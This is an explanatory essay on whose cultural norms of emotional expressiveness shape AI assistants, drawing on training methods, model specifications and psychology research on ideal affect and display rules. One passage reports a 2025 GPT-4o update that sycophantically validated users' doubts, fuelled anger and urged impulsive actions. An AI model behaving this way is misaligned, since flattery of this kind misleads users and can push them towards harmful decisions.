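# Whose norms of emotional expressiveness get built into AI assistants

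## How an AI assistant comes to have an emotional register

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers people in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its replies convey some degree of feeling as well as information, through an exclamation mark, a "well done", a party emoji, or a noticeable lack of these. Cultures differ in which feelings people want to have and which they think one should show, but a handful of companies train assistants partly on the judgements of particular groups of people and then offer the same assistant almost everywhere. Whether this builds one group's norms of emotional expression into a product used worldwide is an empirical question, and research in psychology and machine learning bears on different parts of it.

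### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user types only "I passed my exam". The assistant could congratulate the user and mention that registration for the next level has a deadline. Here are three ways to do this.

| Register | Reply | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | "You PASSED!!! 🎉 Huge congratulations, what fantastic news! Now go and check the registration deadline for the next level!" | Pleasant | High |
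| Calm | "Congratulations, and enjoy the quiet after all that work. When you feel ready, check the registration deadline for the next level." | Pleasant | Low |
| Neutral | "Congratulations. Check the registration deadline for the next level." | Near the midpoint | Near the midpoint |

The replies all have the same content but differ in *emotional register*, which is how much feeling a reply displays, what kind, and at what level of arousal, through wording, punctuation, emoji or (in a spoken assistant) voice. The term describes only this display, not whether the model feels anything.

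Register is easy to confuse with related qualities, of which accuracy is the simplest to distinguish. If registration closed last week, all three replies are equally misleading. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are defaults that context alone may shift, while truthfulness gives way only to an explicit instruction. A user who writes in capitals may get a livelier answer, but the deadline in it should be the same. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) adds experimental support, reporting that researchers could push a model's output towards one emotion or another by adjusting its internal activity, while the model went on conveying content.

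Politeness is also a separate matter. All three replies are polite, but a reply can be rude whether it is excited ("FINALLY!!! Took you long enough!") or calm ("So you did manage it").

Empathy means working out what the other person feels and responding to that. A user who passed by a single mark and lost a scholarship over it might not find an excited reply empathic. *Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) compares a warm and an emotionally neutral style on the same requests. Branch and Covaci set up two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. One prompt called for a warm tone that acknowledges feelings first, the other for facts and next steps without emotional language. When a user wrote that an application had failed and the explanation was unclear, both assistants asked for the rejection notice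 and offered to find the stated reason and the next step, but only the warm one began by saying sorry. Branch and Covaci object that when a public agency's chatbot commiserates in this way, it seems to side with the user against the agency's own decision. The prompts differed in more than emotional register, since the warm one also called for language of partnership ("we can work through this together"), and the study did not test how users react. It does show that an assistant can offer the same help with or without a sympathetic tone.

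Of the traits easily confused with emotional expressiveness, agreement with the user has caused the most trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its hands-on testing had not explicitly looked for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Some of the expert testers had been more concerned about the change in tone and style. Tone was the wrong thing to watch, because an assistant can disagree warmly or endorse a terrible plan in flat prose.

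### Valence and arousal

The two right-hand columns of the table come from a map of emotions that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* runs from calm to activated. Tension, for example, is unpleasant and activated, while sadness is unpleasant and subdued. Researchers divide pleasant states into high arousal positive states (HAP), such as excitement and elation, and low arousal positive states (LAP), such as calm and serenity.

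The excited and calm replies have much the same valence but differ widely in arousal. The neutral reply belongs near the middle of the map, away from the calm one, because calm is a feeling and the neutral reply displays hardly any feeling. Someone who winces at the party emoji might want either the calm reply or the neutral one, so "less excited" doesn't fully describe what they want.

The difference between an effusive model and a reserved one seems to lie mostly in arousal (how intense the emotion is) rather than valence (how positive it is). *REGARD* (2026) compares what models it classes as expressive and models it classes as evasive write about six kinds of subject, including countries, persons and cultural symbols such as monuments and traditions. The expressive models scored higher on arousal for every kind, by between 0.12 and 0.23. The difference in valence was close to zero or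 slightly negative for almost every kind, and reached only 0.07 for cultural symbols. Writing about a monument is not the same as answering a person's good news, but the result is a reason to be careful with instructions such as "be positive", which specify valence but not arousal.

### How training sets the register

Developers start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*. Because the text includes many registers, a base model can continue "I passed my exam" as an excited message, a diary entry or a form letter.

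The model also picks up something like Russell's map. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) recorded the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models as they processed 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. The study covered three model sizes, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In all six models, the main direction along which the emotions varied correlated with human ratings of valence (.71 to .78), and the next direction correlated more weakly with arousal (.36 to .67). Instruction tuning shifted these correlations by less than the thresholds Hollowell had set in advance. The model therefore represents both dimensions before developers turn it into an assistant, though this knowledge of emotions does not yet give it a habit of expressing them.

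An assistant's emotional register comes from *post-training*, which turns the base model into an assistant. First the developer collects example replies and trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If the examples respond to good news with three exclamation marks, the model will tend to do the same. If they come from an older model, the new model can pick up that model's register.

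Next, people compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. These people are the *rater pool*, and the records of their choices are *preference data*. The excited and calm replies above differ only in register, so a rater who picks one is expressing a preference about register, whether or not anyone intended it.

A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these records to score new replies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Companies also use other signals. OpenAI lists correctness, safety, conformity with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers, and its April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users.

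Written guidelines add their writers' preferences. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the October 2025 version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to be "generally hopeful and positive", but without sugar-coating. In one example, a user calls the assistant a favourite AI. In the approved reply, the assistant thanks the user and looks forward to many more conversations. In the rejected reply, it says that being a favourite does not mean much to a large language model. The rejected reply may well be more accurate, but OpenAI faults its manner with the annotation "Deflects the compliment".

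Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it wrote, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which lists warmth among the traits the company hopes for. The document also notes that in professional settings there is "a high bar for a human to express their feelings" and asks Claude to respect similar norms. This is a display rule, a shared norm about who may show which emotion where. Anthropic does not say which country's professional norms it means.

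Before release, employees try out the new model, and OpenAI concedes that this checking has an element of "judgment and taste". After release, the developer can still rewrite the system prompt, which takes hours and needs no retraining. OpenAI did this on a Sunday night in April 2025, the day before it began to withdraw the faulty update. *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) describes a ChatGPT menu that also lets users set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to "More", "Less" or "Default". The most important setting here is "Default", which keeps the assistant's *default register*, the register it uses when nobody has asked for a particular one.

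The best evidence on which of these stages matters most comes from research on expressions of distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied models that produce despairing text when users keep rejecting their answers. They gave the same half-finished replies to the base and tuned versions of three model families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and had another model score the continuations for frustration from 0 to 10. The base models behaved similarly, but tuning made Gemma more prone to expressing distress and the other two less. When the half-finished reply was neutral, tuned Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for tuned Qwen or OLMo.

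Soligo and colleagues also compared two remedies for this frustration. Reassuring text in the prompt lowered Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Brief further training on 280 preference pairs, each contrasting a calm reply with a frustrated one, cut the share of such replies from 35% to 0.3% across the whole set of tests. This was one model, and despair over a number puzzle is very different from enthusiasm about an exam. But 280 pairs is very little data, and if other parts of the register are as easy to change, whoever selects the pairs has a great deal of influence over how an assistant sounds.

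### The argument in five premises

The worry about whose register this is can now take a definite form.

1. Cultures differ in the expressiveness they favour.
2. These differences carry over to what people want from an assistant.
3. The people and documents that shape training represent some cultures more than others.
4. Training turns their preferences into one default register.
5. Changing the language or adding a cultural prompt does not undo it.

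Conclusion: developers deploy one group's norm to everyone.

Each premise could turn out false, and they could fail in quite different ways.

Premise 1, on cultural differences, would be in doubt if people in different countries, asked in comparable terms, agreed on which feelings are desirable and which are fit to show. It would also be much weaker if people within a country differed so much that you could infer little about their norms from where they live. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, draws on earlier research in which East Asian settings favour calm and Latin American settings favour excitement. If that is right, a subdued default would suit some users badly too.

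The emotional style people prefer in other people may not carry over to machines. Someone may value calm in colleagues but enjoy a lively app, or want no feeling from software at all. If a study asked people from several cultures to choose among replies like the three above and they all chose alike, that would refute premise 2, and it would hardly matter who the raters were.

**Who shapes training.** Evidence that the rater pool mirrors the users, or that raters from different cultures score emotional registers the same way, would count against premise 3. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have directly contributed text to the Model Spec. This shows that few people write the guidelines, but not which cultures they come from. Clicks from ordinary users also count against the premise, to the extent that a company gives them weight in training.

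Premise 4, that there is one default, fails if registers vary haphazardly or follow the user's tone. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models predict the emotions that people in different cultures feel, found that models generally lean towards high-arousal emotions and are particularly weak at predicting the subdued emotions typical of Japan. However, a model could misjudge Japanese people's feelings and still write restrained replies. The models also leaned in different directions, GPT-4o towards pleasant high-arousal emotions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet towards unpleasant ones. Together with the split that Soligo and colleagues found between model families, this suggests several defaults rather than one. A default might also match nobody's preference, since probably no group of raters wanted Gemma's despair.

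Writing in Japanese, or adding one line about the user's background, does not reliably bring the register to the local norm. If it did, premise 5 would be false and the problem would be small. Language does have some effect. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models rated high-arousal positive states as more ideal when prompted in English (4.52) than in Chinese (4.12). But English often raised the ratings of calm states as well, so it seems to raise ratings in general more than it switches models from one ideal to another.

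Cultural personas did worse in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026). In happy personal situations, European Americans express emotions that set the self apart from others more strongly than Latin Americans do. Models role-playing the two groups reversed this difference. Both studies examine ratings and role-play, so they don't show how an assistant with a cultural prompt would answer "I passed my exam". If a product has a setting for enthusiasm, users who think to look for it can turn the enthusiasm down.

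## Ideal affect: which feelings people want to have

Much of the evidence for premise 1, that cultures differ in the expressiveness they favour, comes from research on *ideal affect*, the feelings a person would like to have. Ideal affect is different from a norm about showing feelings, since someone can want to feel excited and still think it childish to show it. But psychologists have measured it in tens of thousands of people with much the same questionnaire, so the results give a good idea of how much people differ between cultures and within them.

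### Affect valuation theory

In the 1990s the psychologist Jeanne Tsai compared how European Americans and Asian Americans respond to emotional events in the laboratory, such as sad films and arguments with a partner. Tsai (2024), in *Investigating Culture and Emotion*, recalls disappointment at how little differed. Heart rate and sweating hardly did, and neither did the feelings that people reported, though European Americans smiled more. Brian Knutson, a collaborator, argued that people often fail to live up to their ideals, so culture might influence the ideals more than the responses. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, built *affect valuation theory* on this idea. The theory has three premises of its own:

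1. The feelings people have (their *actual affect*) differ from the feelings they would like to have.
2. Culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect.
3. People act, knowingly or not, so as to reach their ideal affect.

Research has linked ideal affect to which consumer products and doctors people choose, and to how they judge other people's smiles.

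The researchers developed the Affect Valuation Index, a list of about 25 feelings, to measure both kinds of affect. Respondents rate how much they typically feel each one and how much they would "ideally like to feel" it, on average, from 1 (never, or not at all) to 5 (all the time, or an extreme amount). The items cover eight regions of Russell's map of valence and arousal. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) pooled two decades of answers. The table gives the averages for everyone in their sample.

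| Region of the map | Items | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High arousal positive (HAP) | excited, enthusiastic, elated | 2.76 | 3.54 |
| Positive | happy, content, satisfied | 3.20 | 4.23 |
| Low arousal positive (LAP) | calm, peaceful, relaxed | 3.06 | 3.95 |
| Low arousal | idle, inactive, passive | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Low arousal negative | dull, sleepy, sluggish | 2.72 | 1.60 |
| Negative | lonely, sad, unhappy | 2.25 | 1.46 |
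| High arousal negative | hostile, nervous, fearful | 2.20 | 1.51 |
| High arousal | astonished, surprised | 2.06 | 2.35 |

People want more pleasant feelings and fewer unpleasant ones than they have. More surprisingly, people in one sample, over half of whom lived in the United States or Canada, wanted calm more than excitement.

The first premise holds up well in these data. Within each region, the correlation between what people feel and what they would like to feel is between .20 and .48, far lower than you would expect if the two questions measured the same thing. A user's current mood is therefore a poor guide to what they would like to feel, even though an assistant that copies that mood is following it.

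### The two studies of 2006

In the first study, introductory psychology students at Stanford filled in the index. European Americans wanted high-arousal positive states (HAP) more, and low-arousal positive states (LAP) less, than East Asian Americans did. European Americans also wanted excitement more than calm, while East Asian Americans wanted the two about equally.

If the difference was cultural, it should be larger between Americans and people who live in East Asia, so the second study compared European American, Chinese American and Hong Kong Chinese students. The European Americans again wanted excitement more and calm less than the Hong Kong Chinese. The Chinese Americans wanted excitement as much as the European Americans, and wanted calm more than both other groups. Tsai suspects that immigrant parents had passed on an older version of Chinese culture than the one their Hong Kong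 contemporaries grew up with, but the study could not test this.

The groups in both studies differed little in how excited or calm they said they actually felt. Every group also wanted pleasant feelings more than unpleasant ones, so they disagreed only about which pleasant feelings were best.

Tsai and colleagues found that a wider gap between ideal and actual affect went with more symptoms of depression in all three groups. The gap in excitement mattered most for European Americans, and the gap in calm mattered most for Hong Kong Chinese. This is a correlation, and depression could widen the gap. Still, it suggests that the ratings capture something people care about, not just which words they find appealing.

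### Influence and adjustment

Tsai explains the difference by people's goals toward one another. In *Influence and Adjustment Goals*, Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) distinguish *influence*, getting others to act in line with your wishes, from *adjustment*, changing your own behaviour to suit theirs. To influence people you have to speak up, gesture and ask for things, which raises bodily arousal. To adjust to them you have to hold back and notice what they want, which goes with low arousal and broad attention. People who aim to influence should therefore want high arousal states, and those who aim to adjust should want low arousal states. If American culture encourages influence more than East Asian cultures do, Americans should on average want more excitement.

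Results from a survey of 225 European American, 198 Asian American and 145 Hong Kong Chinese students were consistent with this account. Influence goals statistically accounted for all of the group difference in wanting excitement, but adjustment goals accounted for only part of the difference in wanting calm.

The experiments are more convincing because they manipulated the goal. In pairs, one student gave instructions for building a shape and the other followed them. Partway through, the researchers stopped the task and asked them how they would ideally like to feel at that moment. Those giving instructions wanted more excitement and less calm than those following them. In the last experiment, students in the United States and Hong Kong only prepared for one of the two roles, and could choose a CD to help them get ready. In both places, future instructors were more likely than future followers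 to pick stimulating music over tranquil music. European Americans still picked the stimulating music more often than Hong Kong Chinese in both roles, so the role did not cancel the cultural difference. The experiments did show that what a person wants to feel can change within minutes, and a register fixed by country would not adjust to those changes.

The explanation has had mixed results as a general theory of culture. Latin American cultures also stress connection with others, yet people there value excitement over calm. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* attributes this to vibrant positive expression, which helps build relationships in Latin America, whereas the same excitement can harm them in East Asia. Perhaps adjusting to other people sometimes means being lively with them rather than calm. Tsai and colleagues also predicted that people of higher social class, who tend to be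 more individualistic, would want more excitement, but the meta-analysis found that they did not.

People also learn their ideals from books and religious practice. Tsai's team coded 2,610 facial expressions in best-selling storybooks and found wider smiles and more vigorous activities in American books than in Taiwanese ones. They then read preschool children either an exciting story or a calm one. Children who heard the exciting story chose more exciting activities for an ideal playground, whatever their culture, but the story did not change which kind of smile they preferred. In another experiment, Tsai reports, American adults who took eight weeks of meditation classes came to value calm more than people in control groups did, but valued excitement no less. These effects are short-term and partial. But if a storybook can shift what children want, an assistant that people talk to every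 day might gradually change its users' ideals as well as fail to match them.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

By the early 2020s many researchers had used the index in their own studies, including some on sports tourists and amusement park rides. Tsai and colleagues asked these researchers for their raw data and re-analysed each participant's answers. Their article, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in December 2025, draws on 124 datasets with 31,034 people, from 70 published and 18 unpublished reports. Most of the original researchers weren't looking for cultural differences, so they had little reason to publish only the datasets that showed them.

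The main comparison covers 20,798 people: 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians (Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese). The table below shows the differences between European Americans and East Asians in Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The last row compares the two groups on how much more they want (or have) pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones.

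| Kind of feeling | Wanting it | Having it |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal positive | European Americans higher, 0.32 | No reliable difference, 0.08 |
| Low arousal positive | European Americans higher, 0.15 | East Asians higher, 0.08 |
| High arousal negative | East Asians higher, 0.22 | No reliable difference, 0.04 |
| Low arousal negative | East Asians higher, 0.51 | East Asians higher, 0.18 |
| Positive over negative | European Americans higher, 0.48 | European Americans higher, 0.13 |

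In every row, the groups differ more in the feelings they want to have than in the feelings they actually have, as the theory's second premise predicts for culture. The meta-analysis did not test the premise's prediction about temperament.

European Americans still want to feel excitement more than East Asians do, as in the 2006 studies. This difference appeared in studies by Tsai's team and by other teams, among students and other adults, and in published and unpublished data. The 2006 studies also found that Hong Kong Chinese students wanted calm more than European Americans did, but in the pooled data European Americans want it slightly more than East Asians do. This reversal appeared only in other teams' studies, while the two groups did not differ in studies by Tsai's own team.

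East Asian Americans wanted excitement slightly less than European Americans did (d = 0.11), and the two groups did not differ reliably on the other four measures. The results for East Asian Americans varied considerably between studies, probably because they differ widely in how closely they identify with American and East Asian culture. The children of immigrants, for example, may not share the ideals of people whose families have lived in America for five generations.

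The largest differences concern unpleasant feelings. Both groups rate feeling dull, sleepy and sluggish well below their own average, and the figure of 0.51 means that East Asians reject these states less firmly. The last row is more relevant to an assistant's register because it also covers sadness, loneliness and fear, though it includes the dull states and so is not independent evidence. European Americans want to maximize the pleasant and minimize the unpleasant more than East Asians do, and this difference is 1.5 times as large as the one in excitement.

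Suppose a user writes, "I didn't get the job." One assistant replies, "Their loss!!! Something even better is coming!" Another replies, "Take a quiet moment. The right thing will come in its own time." The second reply has much lower arousal, but both offer only optimism. If the meta-analysis is a guide, unbroken positivity may be a bigger cultural mismatch than the difference between excitement and calm, and making an assistant less enthusiastic would not fix it. OpenAI's instruction that its assistant be "generally hopeful and positive" is relevant here, even with its warning against sugar-coating.

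These differences also exist within the West. Birgit Koopmann-Holm, a German psychologist who worked with Tsai, found in four studies that European Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did. American sympathy cards had phrases like "Love lives on", and German ones had phrases like "In deep sadness". Koopmann-Holm then asked people to choose a card for an acquaintance whose father had died. Tsai reports that 36% of European Americans chose a card that dwelt on the loss, compared with 72% of Germans. Choosing words for another person is closer to what an assistant does than rating one's own ideal feelings.

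### What a difference of 0.32 means

The groups differ reliably in how much they want excitement, but the difference is small compared with the variation within each group. We can illustrate this by assuming that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that their means are 0.32 standard deviations apart. Φ(x) denotes the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

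The two curves cross halfway between the means, and the area they share is

2 × Φ(−0.32 / 2) = 2 × Φ(−0.16) ≈ 0.87.

So about 87% of one distribution overlaps with the other. Now draw one European American and one East Asian at random. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so the chance that the European American wants excitement more is

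Φ(0.32 / √2) = Φ(0.226) ≈ 0.59.

With no cultural difference, the chance would be 50%. For the low arousal negative states, which show the largest difference in the table, the same formulas give an overlap of about 80% and a chance of 64%. For wanting positive over negative, they give 81% and 63%.

A developer who gave every East Asian user a calmer assistant because of the 0.32 difference would be wrong about many of them. On the same assumptions, 37% of East Asians want excitement more than the average European American does. Where people live is therefore a poor guide to how much excitement any one person wants, which weakens premise 1. A small average difference can still matter when a company sets a single default for hundreds of millions of people, because it changes how many of them find the default a poor fit.

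### Whether the ratings are comparable

These comparisons are valid only if a rating of 4 means the same thing in every group. Some groups favour the middle of a rating scale and others the ends, whatever the question. To remove these habits, Tsai and colleagues *ipsatized* the scores before comparing groups. They subtracted each person's average over all the items from each of that person's ratings, then divided by that person's standard deviation.

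On a four-item index, one person might rate excited 5, calm 3, surprised 3 and dull 1, while another rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2. Both average 3, but the first person's ratings are twice as spread out. After ipsatizing, their scores are identical: about 1.4 for excited, 0 for calm and surprised, and −1.4 for dull. This removes a distortion if the second person merely avoids the ends of the scale, but it erases a real difference if that person actually wants excitement less and minds dullness less.

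Ipsatized scores are also relative, because each person's scores must average zero. Anyone who rejects the unpleasant items more strongly will therefore tend to score higher on the pleasant ones. This could explain some of the European American lead in both excitement and calm. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the group comparisons with raw scores. Response habits can distort raw scores, but this arithmetic doesn't affect them, so the agreement between the two methods is reassuring.

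The scales did less well on formal tests of comparability. Comparing group averages properly requires *strong invariance*, which roughly means that people in different groups who have the same underlying level of a feeling, or the same desire for it, give the same ratings. Only 5 of the 16 scales (eight for actual affect and eight for ideal) met this condition. Nearly all the raw scales met a weaker condition, that the items are related to the underlying feeling equally strongly in each group. But the *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* report the same test for ipsatized scores, and the ipsatized scale for wanting HAP failed the weaker condition too. Its fit worsened by .028 when the researchers forced the groups to be alike, which is more than the usual limit of .01. The model still fitted well overall, so this doesn't invalidate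 the result. It does mean that the second decimal place of these effect sizes isn't very reliable, and that the small difference in wanting calm (0.15) could be a product of the method.

People may not know which feelings they want. European Americans now rate calm above excitement as an ideal, yet in recent experiments with money they treated excited and calm partners equally well. East Asians also rated calm higher, but they favoured the calm partners. Questionnaires may therefore detect a wish for calm that does not yet affect people's choices.

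### Change over time and differences within the groups

One possible reason for the reversal in calm is that European Americans now want calm more than they did. Their rating of LAP as an ideal rose by 0.009 points a year, or nearly a fifth of a point over two decades. Tsai and colleagues suggest that years of political polarization, financial crises and gun violence have made people want calm more, and that the spread of meditation may have contributed. The statistical evidence for the rise is thin. Its confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.017, and the test of whether the trend differed between the three cultural groups just missed significance (p = .053). No other ideal changed reliably in any group, and European Americans valued excitement as much at the end as at the beginning.

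Some East Asian groups differed more from each other than East Asians as a whole differed from European Americans. South Koreans wanted excitement the most and Japanese the least, with a gap of 0.85 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, a random South Korean would want excitement more than a random Japanese person 73% of the time. Chinese and Taiwanese participants fell in between, closer to the Koreans. Tsai and colleagues had predicted the high Korean score because South Korea has many Christians and a long American military presence, but they did not test either as a cause. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about 600 Korean participants. Even so, one "East Asian" register would suit South Koreans and Japanese about as badly as one global register suits Americans and East Asians, and probably worse. The Chinese figure also needs care because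 two thirds of the Chinese participants came from Hong Kong, according to the counts in the supplement.

Age matters about as much as culture. In all three cultural groups, older people wanted excitement less, by 0.006 points per year of age. Over fifty years, that is 0.3 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation, slightly more than the difference between European Americans and East Asians. The studies compared people of different ages at one time, so this may be a difference between generations rather than an effect of growing older. Older people were also somewhat less averse to low arousal negative states. They wanted calm less than younger people did among East Asians and East Asian Americans, but not among European Americans.

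Women wanted calm more than men did in every group, and the gap (0.063 on the ipsatized scale) was as large as the one between European Americans and East Asians (0.06). Men were less averse than women to feeling hostile, nervous or dull. East Asian women wanted excitement more than East Asian men did, East Asian American women wanted it less than East Asian American men did, and European American women and men did not differ.

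People who placed themselves in a higher social class wanted calm less and minded both kinds of negative state less. Fewer than 8,000 participants reported their class, and most of the studies drew on university students, so the poorest people in these societies are probably missing. People with less money also reported feeling more tired and sluggish, so they may want calm more because they need rest.

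This evidence leaves out most of the world. The United States supplied 52% of the participants and East Asia 25%. All 208 participants from Africa lived in Ghana. No dataset came from an Arab country, and fewer than 200 participants identified as South Asian, Indian or Pakistani. Brazil, Mexico and Colombia contributed about 1,100 in total, but Tsai and colleagues did not compare averages for countries with only a few hundred participants. The idea that Latin Americans favour excitement therefore still rests on separate, smaller studies.

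Researchers have begun to fill the gap for South Asia. *Understanding Cultural Influences on Ideal Emotions in South Asian and Americans* (Dave, 2026) compared 75 Americans with 158 South Asians and reported statistically significant results for both excitement and calm as ideals. All but 13 of the South Asians were 18- to 35-year-olds in India who had signed up with an online survey service, a narrow segment of India's population.

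## Display rules: which feelings people think should be shown

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the term *display rules* in 1969 for the learned rules by which people adjust their expressions to the social situation. These rules bear more directly on an assistant's register than ideals do, because register concerns what a reply shows.

Someone who wants to feel excitement may think it wrong to show it to a stranger, and a waiter who wants a quiet evening may believe that guests deserve a lively welcome. Cultures could therefore agree on which feelings are best but disagree about showing them, or the reverse, so premise 1 needs evidence about both the feelings people value and the feelings they think should be shown.

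### Ways of following a rule

Suppose a friend gives you a birthday present that disappoints you. Matsumoto, Takeuchi and colleagues (1998), in *The contribution of individualism vs. collectivism to cross-national differences in display rules*, list five ways of adjusting what you show:

- *Amplify*: show more disappointment than you feel.
- *Reduce* (the researchers call this deamplifying): show less than you feel.
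- *Neutralize*: show nothing.
- *Mask*: show a different emotion, such as delight.
- *Qualify*: show the disappointment along with something that comments on it, such as a smile to soften it.

You can also show the feeling as it is. The researchers asked 98 American and 56 Japanese students how similar these responses are. In both countries the answers fell along a single line, which the researchers interpreted as the amount of control a person exerts. Open expression was at one end and showing nothing was at the other, even further away than hiding the feeling behind a smile. If readers judge text in the same way, the neutral reply to "I passed my exam" may strike them as someone holding back, rather than as a reply with no particular tone.

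All five definitions compare what a person shows with what the person feels. Only the outward half carries over to an assistant's register.

### The film experiment and its problems

The classic evidence for display rules is an experiment that Friesen reported in 1972. American and Japanese participants watched a stressful film alone and, at another time, with a higher-status experimenter in the room. When they were alone, both groups showed the same signs of disgust, fear and distress. With the experimenter present, many of the Japanese smiled, while the Americans kept showing their negative feelings. Ekman and Friesen took this to mean that the underlying expressions are innate and that a Japanese display rule had led people to mask them.

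However, Friesen recorded faces and never measured anyone's display rules. As Matsumoto and colleagues point out, the researchers inferred the rule from the difference it was supposed to explain. A smile at an experimenter might also be ordinary courtesy rather than an attempt to hide a feeling. And because the experimenter had higher status, the result doesn't show whether the Japanese participants would have smiled at an equal.

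In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, Matsumoto (1990) showed 42 American students in San Francisco and 45 Japanese students in Osaka photographs of faces expressing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The students rated how appropriate it would be for them to show each expression in eight situations, from 0 (not at all) to 8 (very much). The situations included being alone and being with close friends, casual acquaintances or people of higher status.

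Matsumoto expected the answers to depend on whether a culture was *individualist*, putting a person's own needs and wishes first, or *collectivist*, putting the group's first. Members of a collectivist culture would therefore avoid showing negative emotions to family and friends, with whom harmony matters most, and show them more freely to outsiders. Some of the results fitted this prediction. Americans found it more appropriate than Japanese did to show disgust and sadness to family and friends, and Japanese found it more appropriate than Americans did to show anger to outsiders (3.5 against 2.1).

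Across all situations combined, though, the Japanese students rated anger, fear and surprise as more appropriate to show than the Americans did, and only happiness as less appropriate. The ratings also don't account for Friesen's smiles, because the two groups gave similar ratings to showing disgust and sadness to people of higher status, and the Japanese rated showing fear as more acceptable (3.8 against 2.2). Matsumoto's explanation is that display rules are values, whereas people learn how to behave by watching others, so their behavior can differ from the rules they endorse. That is plausible, but it also means that a questionnaire about rules is not a reliable guide to how people act.

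The students' relationship to the other person mattered more than their country for every emotion except surprise, though only barely for happiness. For sadness, ratings were 1.65 points higher with family and friends than with outsiders, while the overall difference between Americans and Japanese was 0.39. For anger, the figures were 1.84 and 1.04. These numbers are rough because the study had only 87 students. Happiness was also the only pleasant expression, so the study can't show whether people would rather see a calm smile or an excited one.

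### The 32-country study

Matsumoto and colleagues later built a better instrument, the Display Rule Assessment Inventory. Its first version lists 14 emotions, two for each of seven facial expressions, and four kinds of people: family, close friends, colleagues and strangers. Respondents imagine feeling each emotion towards each kind of person and choose among the responses above. They answer once for what people should do and once for what they do themselves. *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2005) introduced a revised version, which covers open expression and four ways of modifying it.

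The largest survey with this inventory, *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2008), collected answers from more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. In every country, people endorsed more expression towards their in-groups than towards out-groups, and some control over what they show. Individualist and collectivist cultures differed in how much expression they endorsed overall, and in their norms for particular emotions towards particular groups.

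The 1998 study tested how much of the difference between countries individualism explains, by measuring the individualism and display rules of 601 students in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia. The researchers predicted that individualism would account for most of the difference, but it accounted for about 30%. The Japanese students were also less collectivist towards their families than the Americans were, and more collectivist towards strangers. This is hard to reconcile with the standard account, which attributes Japanese restraint to loyalty to the group.

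Surveys like these measure beliefs. Matsumoto and Hwang (2012), in *Culture and Emotion*, propose that culture most influences people's attitudes and ideas about emotion, and least influences immediate reactions such as facial expressions. Differences in display rules may therefore overstate how differently people behave. This possible overstatement matters less for an assistant, because users judge its replies by their beliefs about what is fitting.

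### Expressive collectivists

In Latin America, close ties go with open expression. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* connects this with *simpatía*, the ideal of being warm, polite and easygoing, which keeps relationships harmonious by avoiding negativity. This does not fit a common reading of the research, that collectivist cultures call for restraint. Most of the support for that reading comes from comparing Americans with East Asians.

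Russell's map of valence and arousal leaves out a distinction needed to describe the emotions Latin Americans express. *Socially engaging* emotions connect a person to others, while *socially disengaging* emotions set the person apart as an individual. Both kinds can be pleasant or unpleasant.

| | Engaging | Disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Closeness to others, friendly feelings | Pride, self-esteem |
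| Unpleasant | Guilt, shame | Anger, frustration |

Two replies to good news about an exam can be equally pleasant and lively but still differ on this dimension. One might focus on the user's achievement ("You should be so proud of yourself!"), and the other on the people around the user ("Your family will be so happy for you!").

Cristina Salvador and colleagues used this distinction in *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America*. Their first study compared people in Chile and Mexico with European Americans. The 598 participants rated their expression of 12 emotions in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6, according to *Expressing Social Emotions*, which puts the same questions to language models. The emotions were the eight in the table plus calm, happy, unhappy and elated.

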